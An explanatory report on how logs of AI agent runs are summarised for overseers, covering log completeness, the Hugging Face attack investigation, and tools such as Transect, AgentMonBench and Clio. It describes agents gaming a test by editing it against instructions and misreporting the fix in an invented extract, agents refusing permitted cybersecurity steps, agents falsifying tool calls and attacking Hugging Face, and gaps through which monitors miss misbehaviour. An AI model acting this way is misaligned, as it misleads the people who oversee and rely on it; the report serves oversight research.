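# Natural-language summaries of AI system behaviour for human oversight and auditing

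## Why overseers read summaries instead of logs

An AI agent is a language model that does a task by calling tools, such as a search engine, a code editor or a command line, and choosing each step based on what the last one returned. The software around the agent can record every call and result, but few people read the record in full because agents produce far more of it than anyone has time for. Instead, a developer, regulator or investigator reads a summary in ordinary language of what the system did, and uses it to decide whether to accept the work, stop the system or look further.

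An overseer is a person who monitors, reviews or audits an AI system and can act on what they find. How well overseers do this depends partly on how the record of the system's behaviour was summarised and on how they interpret the summary.

### What a log contains

A run is one attempt by an AI system at one task, from the first instruction to the last output. A log records the inputs, outputs, tool calls, tool results and metadata of a system in use. A transcript is the part of the log that contains the messages and tool calls of one run, in order. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) groups the same material by stage. Inputs are everything the agent has before it acts, including its instructions and tools; execution is the loop of reasoning, tool calls and errors; outputs include the final submission and the outcome.

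The extract below is invented. Its event types follow the session log that *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes for coding agents. Kainan and Hershman work at JFrog, which sells software tools in this area, and their paper describes a design but does not report on its use.

| Time | Event | Content | Result returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Instruction | Make the failing invoice test pass. Do not edit the tests. | |
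| 09:14:10 | Tool call | Run all tests | 47 passed, 1 failed: expected 20.15, got 20.14 |
| 09:14:31 | Reasoning | The total is one cent short, so the rounding is probably wrong. | |
| 09:14:50 | Tool call | Edit the invoice code: round the total instead of each line | File saved |
| 09:15:04 | Tool call | Run all tests | 47 passed, 1 failed: expected 20.15, got 20.14 |
| 09:15:40 | Tool call | Edit the invoice test: change the expected total to 20.14 | File saved |
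| 09:15:52 | Tool call | Run all tests | 48 passed |
| 09:16:05 | Final reply | I corrected the rounding in the invoice total. All 48 tests pass. | |

The full log would also include metadata: an identifier for the run, the model's version, and the name and version of the harness (the program that connects the model to its tools). A reader doesn't need a summary of a log this short, because the forbidden edit is easy to see at 09:15:40. But real tool results can fill pages with file contents and error messages, and one research run came to about 13 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

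A summary cannot restore what the log left out. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures of how complete a log is. Action coverage rate is the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the share of required fields that an auditor can recover for each recorded action. Suppose the harness had kept all five tool calls in the extract but dropped the names of the edited files and the content of the edits. Coverage would still be five out of five, but nobody could tell from the log whether the agent obeyed the instruction to leave the tests alone. Nian and colleagues treat "undecidable" as a third verdict beside "comply" and "violate". They prove that if none of the relevant steps records a field that a policy needs, the log cannot show whether the agent complied with that policy, however many events it contains. Such a log therefore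 cannot support a summary that reports compliance.

### Who reads accounts of AI behaviour

The most common reader of these summaries is probably the developer who gives an agent a coding task, reads its final message and decides whether to accept the change. Misuse teams at AI companies look for fraud, hacking or abuse across many users, and need to know which accounts to examine and whether a pattern is growing.

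Evaluators, who test models, read accounts of runs because test scores can mislead. A model may fail because a tool broke, or pass because it found the answer rather than working it out. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes using logs both to understand a model's capabilities and propensities and to check whether an evaluation worked as intended. It adds that the field still lacks a standardised approach.

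Incident investigators and outside auditors begin work after the event. Nian and colleagues describe a company's agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The auditor must find out what happened, whether it broke the company's policy, and who or what was responsible. The query and the email are not enough to answer these questions. If a policy check had blocked an earlier draft and the agent had then reworded it, the auditor might judge the same email quite differently.

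Outside auditors also depend on the company to provide the records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, wants independent investigators to have complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved. A company's own summary would be a poor substitute for any of these.

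Different readers need different amounts of detail. A developer may be content with two sentences, while an investigator needs the order of events and the failed attempts. This is one reason *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* recommends choosing a purpose before reading any transcripts, since the purpose determines how much evidence a claim needs.

### The scale of the Hugging Face investigation

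In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, sent over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which were often many millions of tokens long.

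A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts in the set held only a million tokens, one person would need about 65,000 hours, or more than thirty working years, to read them all.

So the investigators relied heavily on model-written analysis. They used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, often in nested trees where one agent managed many others, to look for patterns and pick out passages for people to inspect. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. OpenAI also raised the rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much for the investigators to read carefully, and METR says they "had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent in practice".

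In the report, one analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to take on the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Its write-up of one episode did not make clear that the behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the episode, it replied that the first write-up might have overstated the concern.

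The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis even though about 5% of the agents under investigation were instances of the same model. They saw no case in which it lied in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have caught one.

These are the investigators' own judgements, and nobody measured an error rate. They believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but that without AI help the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the days they had. The summaries made it possible to reach an answer but left it less certain, which is the usual tradeoff.

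The record was also incomplete. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that they could see only a bit over 90% because parts of the transcripts were missing. Agents had also deliberately falsified tool calls in over 7% of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but a cleverer falsification would have passed into a summary as fact.

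### From the log to the reader

A person or program turns the log of each run into a run summary, which describes what happened in that run. An aggregate summary then describes a pattern across many runs or users. Its writer chooses words for the pattern, a reader interprets them, and ideally someone checks the result against the logs.

A company might have 400 runs like the invented one. A model summarises each run, and 12 of the summaries report that the agent edited a test against its instructions. The aggregate summary might describe this as "3% of runs", "some runs" or "rarely". A manager uses that wording to estimate how often this will happen next month, and perhaps decides to let the agent work unattended. A careful colleague would open several of the 12 transcripts to check whether the summaries describe them correctly, and some of the other 388 to check whether the summaries missed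 anything.

Errors pass from earlier steps in this chain to later ones, and rarely the other way. If the run summaries had only repeated each agent's closing message, and those messages had been like the one in the extract, the count would have been zero, and choosing carefully between "rarely" and "some" could not have corrected it.

Much therefore depends on who writes the first summary. It may be a self-report, which is the agent's own written account of the work it has just done, like the final reply in the extract. A self-report takes almost no effort to produce and is available as soon as the run ends, but its author is the system under review, and agents' accounts of their own work are often unreliable. In the extract, the agent mentions the rounding, which did not fix the test, and omits the edit that did.

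A separate model can read the transcript afterwards. Given the extract, it might write, "The agent changed the rounding, which did not help, then altered the expected value in a test against its instructions." That sentence is far better for an overseer, but it depends on how the second model interprets the transcript and selects what matters. The Hugging Face investigation gives an idea of how that can go wrong.

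The last source of summaries is a fixed template or program, which fills set phrases with values from the log, such as "5 tool calls, 2 files changed, 3 test runs, last result 48 passed." The same log always yields the same text. A program could flag the forbidden edit if someone had already written a rule about test files, but it cannot judge meaning. Kainan and Hershman limit its role to claims that can be settled by comparing two fields, which excludes whether a code change met a requirement written in prose.

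In practice, the kinds mix. For example, the record that Kainan and Hershman propose for a finished piece of work contains fixed fields for tools, models and the accountable person, links to the logs, and an optional prose summary. Their example of the prose is "Three sessions produced commit bf02510", where a commit is a saved change to a codebase. A digital signature on the whole record establishes who produced it and reveals later changes, but as they point out, a valid signature does not make the claims inside true or complete.

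### Duties to keep logs and duties to understand them

The EU's AI Act treats recording what a system does and understanding it as separate matters. It sets duties for providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and for deployers, who use them. Its provisions on logging and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems, which are systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and AI connected with the regulated products in Annex I. Being an agent does not make a system high-risk, and the invented coding agent would probably not qualify.

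The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Providers of other systems must work out what level of traceability suits their system's purpose.

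The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A model-written summary of a log is also AI output, so the same caution is sensible there, whether or not the article strictly covers it.

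*Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and notify the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must also keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

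A company could meet that last duty without anyone opening a log. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* comes closest to connecting the logs with the people who might read them. It requires the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, mechanisms that let deployers "properly collect, store and interpret the logs". None of the four articles mentions a written summary of the log or sets an accuracy standard for one.

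Recording an agent's actions also takes less time than understanding the records. Nian and colleagues report that checking actions before they run and writing tamper-evident records of them added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. The Hugging Face investigators spent six days and about $400,000 in credits trying to understand existing records.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The previous date for Annex I systems was 2 August 2027, according to *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank. The Parliament and Council said they postponed the duties because technical standards and the national bodies that supervise compliance were late. High-risk systems already on the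 market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

A similar division appears in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities drawn up by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries around a meeting in May 2026. Its companion report on agents sets out ten non-binding principles. Under the auditability principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and after it. Developers should provide logs that capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, and an interface where users can inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers should protect the logs against tampering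 and use them for alerts.

Under a separate principle, legibility, developers should make the record comprehensible by combining plan summaries, tool traces and signs of compliance into a coherent account of each stage. A reviewer would get lost in a bare list of actions. But a coherent account can still be inaccurate, like the hypothetical coding agent's closing message.

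## Turning the log of one run into text

Turning the log of a finished run into a written account has six parts: putting the record in order, dividing it into phases, extracting recorded facts, labelling behaviour, writing the text, and linking the text to the log. The invented invoice run, in which a user told a coding agent to fix a failing test without editing the tests, is short enough to illustrate all six.

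A program first numbers the events, which is easy here because one agent worked alone and every event has a timestamp. It then divides the run into four phases, in which the agent diagnosed the problem, changed the rounding, edited the test and reported back. Fixed rules can pull out recorded facts, such as the five tool calls and the result of each test run. A judge model (a language model that labels, rates or checks text) then reads the phases and labels the test edit as a breach of the user's instruction.

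The same model or another one can now write: "The agent changed the expected total in the test (09:15:40), although the user had told it not to edit the tests (09:14:02)." The times are source links, which point from a statement to the log passage that supports it. A reader who doubts the account can check those two lines instead of reading the whole log.

### What a rule can count and what needs interpretation

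A scanner is any automated method that looks for a pattern in logs, using either a fixed rule or a judge model. Dubois and colleagues list what fixed rules can extract: the number of messages and tokens, tool errors, and the points where an agent hit a limit or submitted an answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* gives the example of a scanner that finds attempts to call unavailable tools. Evaluators who see many such attempts might add the missing tools, since otherwise the test would understate what the model can do. Inspect Scout, which the institute built with the software developer Meridian Labs, is an open-source program that runs both rule-based and model-based scanners.

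Many of the things that overseers want to know are only partly countable.

| Question | What a rule can extract | What someone must interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Did a tool problem cause the failure? | "Command not found" in a tool result | Whether the agent could have worked around it |
| Did the agent refuse? | Phrases such as "I cannot help with" | Whether it avoided the task in other words |
| Did it take a shortcut? | A pass after unusually few steps | Whether the route was legitimate |
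| Where did the effort go? | Tokens used at each step | Whether a step was research or preparation |

Intent is the hardest, because a log can only record what the agent did and what it wrote about its reasons.

### How a keyword search missed refusals

Dubois and colleagues set out seven steps for log analysis. The analyst decides what the analysis is for, organises the logs in a database, reads some of them, narrows the question to signals that a scanner could detect, builds the scanner, validates it against known answers, and uses the results. These steps mostly serve to answer one question about many runs, but the same choices of signals and scanners determine what goes into an account of a single run.

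Their worked example began with 40 cybersecurity challenges in which agents had to find hidden strings of text. The scores were unexpectedly low. When the researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found that some agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway.

To see how common refusals were, they searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few, but on reading further they saw that models refused in many different ways, especially across model generations, and that some clear refusals contained none of the obvious keywords. A keyword search can also flag messages that aren't refusals, since an agent can write "sorry" after a typing error.

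They therefore had a judge model sort the transcripts into four categories. These were no refusal, for an agent that earnestly tried the task; partial refusal, for one that showed some refusal but made meaningful progress; indirect refusal, for one that avoided the task without openly declining; and critical refusal, for one that refused persistently and never attempted the task. The judge read whole transcripts because an agent may decline at first and comply later, and a scanner that stopped at the first refusal would have missed the compliance.

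In early trials the judge sometimes carried on with the cybersecurity challenge instead of grading it, so the researchers changed the prompt. They later noticed that some agents gave up, claiming that a challenge was unsolvable or that the test environment had problems, and they widened the definition of "indirect refusal" to include abandoning a task as unsolvable. Some of these agents may have been avoiding the work and others honestly mistaken, but a reader who sees only the words "indirect refusal" cannot tell which.

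### Labelling a long run with Transect

Four categories can describe refusals, but describing a run that lasts for days takes more structure. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, present an open-source package for this purpose in *Transect*. The package is built on Inspect Scout.

Before analysing a run, the user writes a Spec, a configuration that describes the task and defines the categories of behaviour to look for. The user can apply the same Spec to every run in a family of similar evaluations, and chooses the judge models separately.

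A judge model has to choose from a fixed list of categories and cannot make up new names for each run. This makes runs easier to compare, but it leaves behaviour that nobody anticipated without a name. The built-in scanners always offer "none of the above", because a judge that has to choose among unsuitable categories can give consistent but wrong answers. Pilditch and colleagues warn that a judge may overlook the mismatch even with that option.

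Transect numbers the agents' outputs and uses those numbers as a shared timeline, which shows the order of outputs but not the time between them. Its structural scanners work without a model, extracting from recorded events the tokens used, messages from human operators, and context compactions, which are points where the software shortens the material an agent is working from so that the agent can continue. Its judged scanners use judge models to divide the run into labelled phases and to label each sub-agent, an agent that the main agent starts to do part of the work. A reviewer might notice on the timeline that the main agent changed activity just after a compaction, and can then open the passage to check whether the two were connected.

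In the last step, a judge model receives the phase labels and a selection of excerpts, and writes a headline and a short summary for each phase. By default, each excerpt from a message or from the agent's reasoning has at most 300 characters, or about 50 words. Transect can put the same labelling question to a judge several times and report how often the answers agree, but this agreement rate covers only the labels. Many overseers will read the prose first, but it gets less checking than anything else in the report.

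If a judge leaves a gap in the labels, Transect fills it with an earlier label, and it also assigns phases to outputs that the judge never received. An unbroken band of labels therefore doesn't mean that a judge considered every output. The data tables record which labels Transect added.

### A research run with 79 sub-agents

Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated Transect on one run from a set of research evaluations by the CRUX initiative. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, had to produce a paper on how to detect when a change in incoming data would make a certain kind of classifier less accurate. Its brief was based on a finished but unpublished machine-learning paper. A human operator helped with practical difficulties but did not direct the research.

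The main agent made 554 tool calls, started 79 sub-agents, received 57 operator messages and went through 8 context compactions. The run generated about 13 million tokens, 89% of them in delegated work.

For this run, Pilditch and colleagues added two judged scanners, which labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs by the kind of research activity and the stage of the project. The judge, also Claude Opus 4.7, labelled each output five times, and under both schemes all five answers agreed for about 82% of the outputs. This measures only consistency, since a misunderstanding that the judge repeated five times would also count as agreement.

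The combined view showed that the agent spent a long opening period setting up its tools and permissions, with frequent messages from the operator. In the middle of the run, it alternated between building a benchmark, evaluating methods and trying to disprove the main claim. It spent the last part drafting and reviewing the paper. Self-review and writing together used 10.7 million of the 14.5 million tokens of "new work", while thinking up solutions used about 22,000. New work includes input and output but excludes text that the model reread from a cache, so its total differs from the 13 million above.

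Only 2 of the 580 outputs had the label "Hypothesising", compared with 56 for "Reflecting". Pilditch and colleagues say the agent may have done little hypothesising, or the scanner may have missed it because each output gets only one main label. The count could also miss ideas that sub-agents developed, because the research labels cover only the main agent's outputs. In both outputs labelled "Hypothesising", the main agent passed the work to a sub-agent. The token totals have a related weakness, since a sub-agent's tokens count towards whatever the main agent was doing when it launched the sub-agent.

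Other findings needed less interpretation. Pilditch and colleagues checked the agent's 46 references against public databases and could not confirm 18 of them, compared with 4 of 69 in the human-written paper. A reviewer would know which references to look up, although the failed checks do not prove that the agent invented any.

The study shows that the Transect software can produce a readable account of a very long run, which is useful. It did not measure whether people who use the software work faster or miss less, so whether the account improves oversight is still unknown.

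### What source links can and cannot do

Dubois and colleagues report that judge models sometimes produce plainly false claims about what a transcript contains. They recommend requiring the judge to cite the relevant lines, which they say reduces such claims and helps people check the remaining claims. They base this advice on practice and give no experiment that measures the effect.

In a Transect report, a reviewer can follow any label or event back to the outputs behind it, provided someone has kept the original transcripts. Without them, Transect can rebuild the report from its stored results, but the excerpts will be missing.

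A program can check that a linked passage exists more easily than it can check that the passage supports the statement. In the research run, one sub-agent opened a review of the draft paper after receiving instructions to fix nine problems. The judge labelled this as "responding to assessment" all five times. The linked passage shows that the sub-agent opened the file, but a reviewer would have to read the later edits to find out whether it fixed anything. Checking links also can't reveal what an account leaves out, because links are attached only to the statements it includes.

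### Arranging the evidence before a model reads it

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts with source links instead of adding them at the end. It proposes the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, which arranges a log or codebase so that a model, called the monitor, can more easily find the decisions a user should check.

A program builds the graph by fixed rules, without calling a language model. For a transcript, it first splits the agent's side into pieces of evidence. Each paragraph of a reply is one piece, and so is each tool call together with its result. Every piece keeps an identifier and its position in the log.

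The program then groups the pieces that belong to the same request, using explicit cues such as tool-call identifiers and links between messages. Each group contains what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it reported. In the invoice run, one group would contain the instruction not to edit the tests, the forbidden edit and the final reply, which doesn't mention the edit. Finally, the program gathers the groups into tasks and connects tasks that follow or refer to one another.

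For a codebase, the groups consist of conditions, operations and results, and the connections run between functions that call each other or pass data.

### How AgentMonBench tests the graph

Sun and colleagues also built AgentMonBench, which consists of three sets of 100 software-engineering examples.

SpecGAP starts with detailed task documents and the code that implements them. Sun and colleagues deleted 484 requirements from the documents, and the monitor has to find behaviour in the code that its document no longer specifies. They produced the reference answers by having a model trace each deleted requirement to the code in two independent ways, after which people chose the better result or corrected it.

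SilentSwap changes the code and leaves the document as it is. Each example has five changes in behaviour that the existing tests don't catch. For every change, Sun and colleagues wrote a new test that had to pass on the original code and fail on the altered code, so the answers don't depend only on a reviewer's opinion.

FeedbackTrace is the only set made from transcripts, so it is the most relevant to run summaries. Each example is a real coding session that stops just before the user objects to something the agent did or changes a requirement in response to it. The monitor must name the decision the user should have been able to confirm and cite one or two passages as evidence. A model drafted the answers, but human reviewers reworded all 100 and changed the evidence in 36. Sun and colleagues kept only sessions with a single decision of this kind, which makes the test simpler than ordinary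 use.

The table shows scores from 0 to 1 for six of the eight monitors, first with the raw material and then with the graph. Two judge models scored the columns for missing requirements and decisions, and fixed rules produced the scores in the other two.

| Monitor | SpecGAP: missing requirements identified | SilentSwap: changed code located | FeedbackTrace: decision identified | FeedbackTrace: expected evidence cited |
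|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.480 → 0.493 | 0.550 → 0.610 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.275 → 0.392 | 0.417 → 0.623 | 0.513 → 0.508 | 0.540 → 0.580 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.378 → 0.480 | 0.480 → 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.376 → 0.372 | 0.262 → 0.492 | 0.415 → 0.480 | 0.540 → 0.600 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.420 → 0.505 | 0.550 → 0.610 |
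| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 → 0.526 | 0.560 → 0.708 | 0.443 → 0.518 | 0.510 → 0.570 |

The graph raised the score in 67 of 72 comparisons across eight monitors and nine measures. It most reliably helped the monitors find the right place in the code or the log. But even the best monitors cited an expected passage in only 61% of the FeedbackTrace sessions.

The gains in understanding were less consistent. With the graph, GPT-5.6 Terra did slightly worse at naming the decision in FeedbackTrace and at supporting it with evidence, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did slightly worse at identifying missing requirements and at asking useful questions about them.

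Sun and colleagues then examined where three of the monitors had failed while using the graph. In every FeedbackTrace failure, the monitor had received the expected passages but named the wrong decision or described it incompletely. Each monitor failed in this way in 55 to 66 of the 100 sessions, depending on the judge. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model with access to the right part of a log will report it properly.

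Every session in the main test contained a decision to find, so Sun and colleagues ran another test to measure false alarms, with 50 sessions that needed an alert and 50 that did not. GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alert in 88% of the sessions that needed none with the raw material, and in 84% with the graph. For GLM-5.3, the graph reduced the rate from 36% to 16%. On SilentSwap, the graph increased Luna's false alarm rate from 52% to 58%. An overseer who received false alarms at Luna's rate would probably stop reading the alerts.

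The monitors ran with reasoning switched off or set low, so the scores may understate what these models can do. The sessions were also fairly short, averaging about 54,000 tokens with a maximum of about 327,000. Even so, three monitors given the raw material cited an expected passage in an average of 67% of sessions in the shortest third, but 42% in the longest. The graph added about 11 percentage points in the longest third, but nobody has tested it on anything close to the length of the 13-million-token run.

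Sun and colleagues also built the graph into a review procedure for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ran each of five research tasks once with the procedure and once without. In one task, a check of an outside service passed because the software had reused a stored response. Codex reported a successful check when it ran without the procedure, but with the procedure it stated that the live connection remained unverified. The procedure also included checklists and prompts to stop and review, so the graph may not be the only cause of the difference.

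### Choices that change the account

Two analysts can get different accounts from the same run's log. One reason is the wording of the labels. A judge model may respond to a category's name as well as its definition, so Transect includes a tool that replaces the names with neutral codes and keeps the definitions. If the assigned labels then change more than they do when the labelling is repeated unchanged, the analyst has reason to recheck the wording.

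A rate also depends on the unit being counted. An agent that declines once and then finishes the task has written one refusing message, but most people wouldn't say it refused the task. In the research run, merging neighbouring outputs with the same project label turned 580 outputs into 129 phases, so a rate per output would differ from a rate per phase even with the same labels.

If a task has several attempts and the user doesn't select any, Transect analyses the earliest successful one by default. The resulting account could be accurate in every detail and still give no sign that the other attempts failed.

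A different judge model can reverse a finding. Two judges marked the same SilentSwap answers from Kimi K3 for whether they identified the right code. The graph lowered the score from 0.590 to 0.545 with GLM-5.2 as judge, but raised it from 0.430 to 0.570 with Qwen3.7-Max. The two judges agreed on whether the graph had helped in 40 of 48 such comparisons, but a report based on one judge would not have revealed the disagreements.

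Delegated work is probably the largest gap. By default, Transect labels a sub-agent from the instructions that the main agent gave it. If the main agent asks for a literature survey and the sub-agent spends its whole run debugging, the label will still be about literature. Pilditch and colleagues provide an experimental setting that also gives the judge a limited digest of what the sub-agent did, but it is off by default. The research run used only the instructions, so the role labels for its sub-agents, which produced 89% of its tokens, describe what the main agent asked for and not necessarily what the sub-agents did.

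## Summarising thousands of runs or users

When a company's agents complete thousands of runs a day, a model can summarise each run, but nobody will read thousands of summaries. Overseers therefore need an aggregate summary. A model can write one by reading the run summaries together, a program can group similar runs, or a scanner can check every run for one behaviour. Large analyses often combine these methods.

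### Summarising the summaries

In October 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. AI companies usually look for misuse with classifiers, which score one interaction at a time for known kinds of harm. But a single request for Claude to click a button on a website looks harmless whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

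*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic summarises large numbers of interactions. A model first condenses each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a structured summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted, any real-world effects, and details such as the language used.

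A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report breaks down the types of use, analyses possible harm and cites representative interactions. The prompt defines tiers of harm with examples, and the model assigns a tier so that staff know which reports to read.

The method works because the summaries are short. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If 400 interactions averaged 100,000 tokens each, they would total 40 million tokens, far too many to fit. Summaries of 300 tokens each would total only 120,000.

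Suppose one account sends 400 requests, each asking Claude to open a different web page and click an advert. A typical first-stage summary might read, "The user asked Claude to open a recipe site and click a banner for running shoes. Claude clicked it and closed the page." Nothing in that summary suggests fraud. But a model that reads all 400 summaries can detect that the user never visits a site twice, never reports a bug and only ever clicks adverts. Its report might describe probable advertising fraud and cite five of the clicks.

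This depends on the detail in the first summaries. If they had mentioned only "a button", the second model would have had no good way to tell fraud from testing. Whoever writes the first prompt therefore has to guess which details will matter in combination before anyone has seen the pattern.

The system can also find unlisted harms. The model is instructed to flag specified potential harms and any other plainly harmful use. It flagged attempts to buy components and precursor chemicals for explosives, which the specification had not covered. This is encouraging, but Sumers and colleagues do not report how many unlisted harms it missed.

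A click farm could avoid notice by using 400 accounts for one click each, because a model that reads one user's activity at a time could not compare accounts.

### Grouping similar conversations with Clio

Anthropic's Clio looks for patterns across many users (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). It first extracts attributes of each conversation, called "facets". A program can compute simple facets, such as the number of messages, while a model writes a short description of others, such as the topic.

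Another model converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then sorts the conversations into *k* groups, or clusters. It starts with *k* centre points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. The analyst chooses *k*, which can be in the thousands.

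A model then reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description for it. Clio then arranges the clusters into a hierarchy. In an example from a public dataset, a user asked for a caption for a video about marketing small businesses. Clio placed the request in a cluster about social media captions, which was part of a broader cluster about social media content, within one about digital marketing.

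Tamkin and colleagues estimated that Clio could process 100,000 conversations for about $49. They assumed an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation, so agent runs with millions of tokens would cost far more to process.

Clio can catch abuse that checking each user separately would miss. In one case, it found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic, sent from many accounts. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated and removed them.

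To validate Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. People also checked each stage on real conversations:

| What people checked | Result |
|---|---|
| 200 conversation summaries | 96% accurate |
| Titles of 100 clusters from ordinary conversations | 99% accurate |
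| Titles of 83 clusters from conversations that safety tools had flagged | 96% accurate |
| 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters | On average, 3% of a cluster's conversations did not clearly belong |

The conversation summaries failed mainly by leaving out some of the user's requests when a long conversation covered several topics. This could matter a great deal for agents, whose runs often involve many kinds of work.

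The figures also come from descriptions of topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against citing these figures for questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, which the original study did not validate. Overseers mostly ask about behaviour, so Clio's 94% is weak evidence of how well Clio would sort runs by, for example, whether an agent ignored an instruction.

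### What happens to rare behaviour

Clio protects privacy partly by dropping any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, however serious the consequences.

If an agent deleted a user's backups in 12 of 100,000 runs, and those 12 runs formed their own cluster, Clio would drop the cluster if the minimum size were 50. Anthropic now merges some undersized clusters, so the deletions might instead appear under a title that covers several unrelated activities.

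The 12 runs could also end up in a large cluster called "organise and clean up files". If that cluster has 1,000 runs and the model that writes the title reads 50 at random, the chance that the sample includes none of the deletions is about (1 − 50/1,000)¹², or 54%. Even if the sample includes one, the model will probably leave it out of the title because its instructions are to describe common themes.

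Anthropic removes the size limit for safety investigations because it needs to find and act against particular accounts, but this solves only part of the problem. A few unusual runs can still go unnoticed in a large cluster, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

Cluster size isn't a reliable count. According to Anthropic's appendix, k-means may split one topic across several clusters, and two analyses of the same data will produce different clusters. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Anthropic recommends measuring how common something is by sorting conversations into fixed categories, and then using clusters to understand what each category contains.

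Fixed categories need a "nothing notable" option, however, for the same reason that Transect's scanners offer "none of the above". In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, a model asked for each user's attitude to running might decide that a user who wanted book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is a stationary activity. Similarly, if an analyst asks what the agent did wrong in each run, the model will report faults even in faultless runs.

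Cluster titles can also overstate harm. Clio's prompt slightly favours titles that clearly describe harm, and Claude tends to name a problem even when it is minor, so ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". This helps staff find real problems, but a title may describe the worst conversations in a cluster better than the typical ones.

### Turning a loose description into a rule

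An overseer looking for a specific behaviour can search for it directly, but has to define it first. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about the work of the AI research organisation Transluce, Schwettmann notes that people struggle to agree on what counts as sycophancy (roughly, telling users what they want to hear). Transluce's tool Docent helps turn such an idea into a rubric, a written decision procedure that a judge model applies to every run.

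One example in Transluce's documentation is "Cases where the agent repeatedly calls a missing utility". This wording leaves unclear whether two calls are enough, or whether trying the same tool under another name counts. Docent reads a sample of transcripts, proposes a rubric and asks the user about unclear cases. After a few exchanges, the rubric might be, "Match if the agent calls the same command at least three times after an error message has stated that it does not exist." The judge model can then apply this to the whole collection, and Docent counts the matches.

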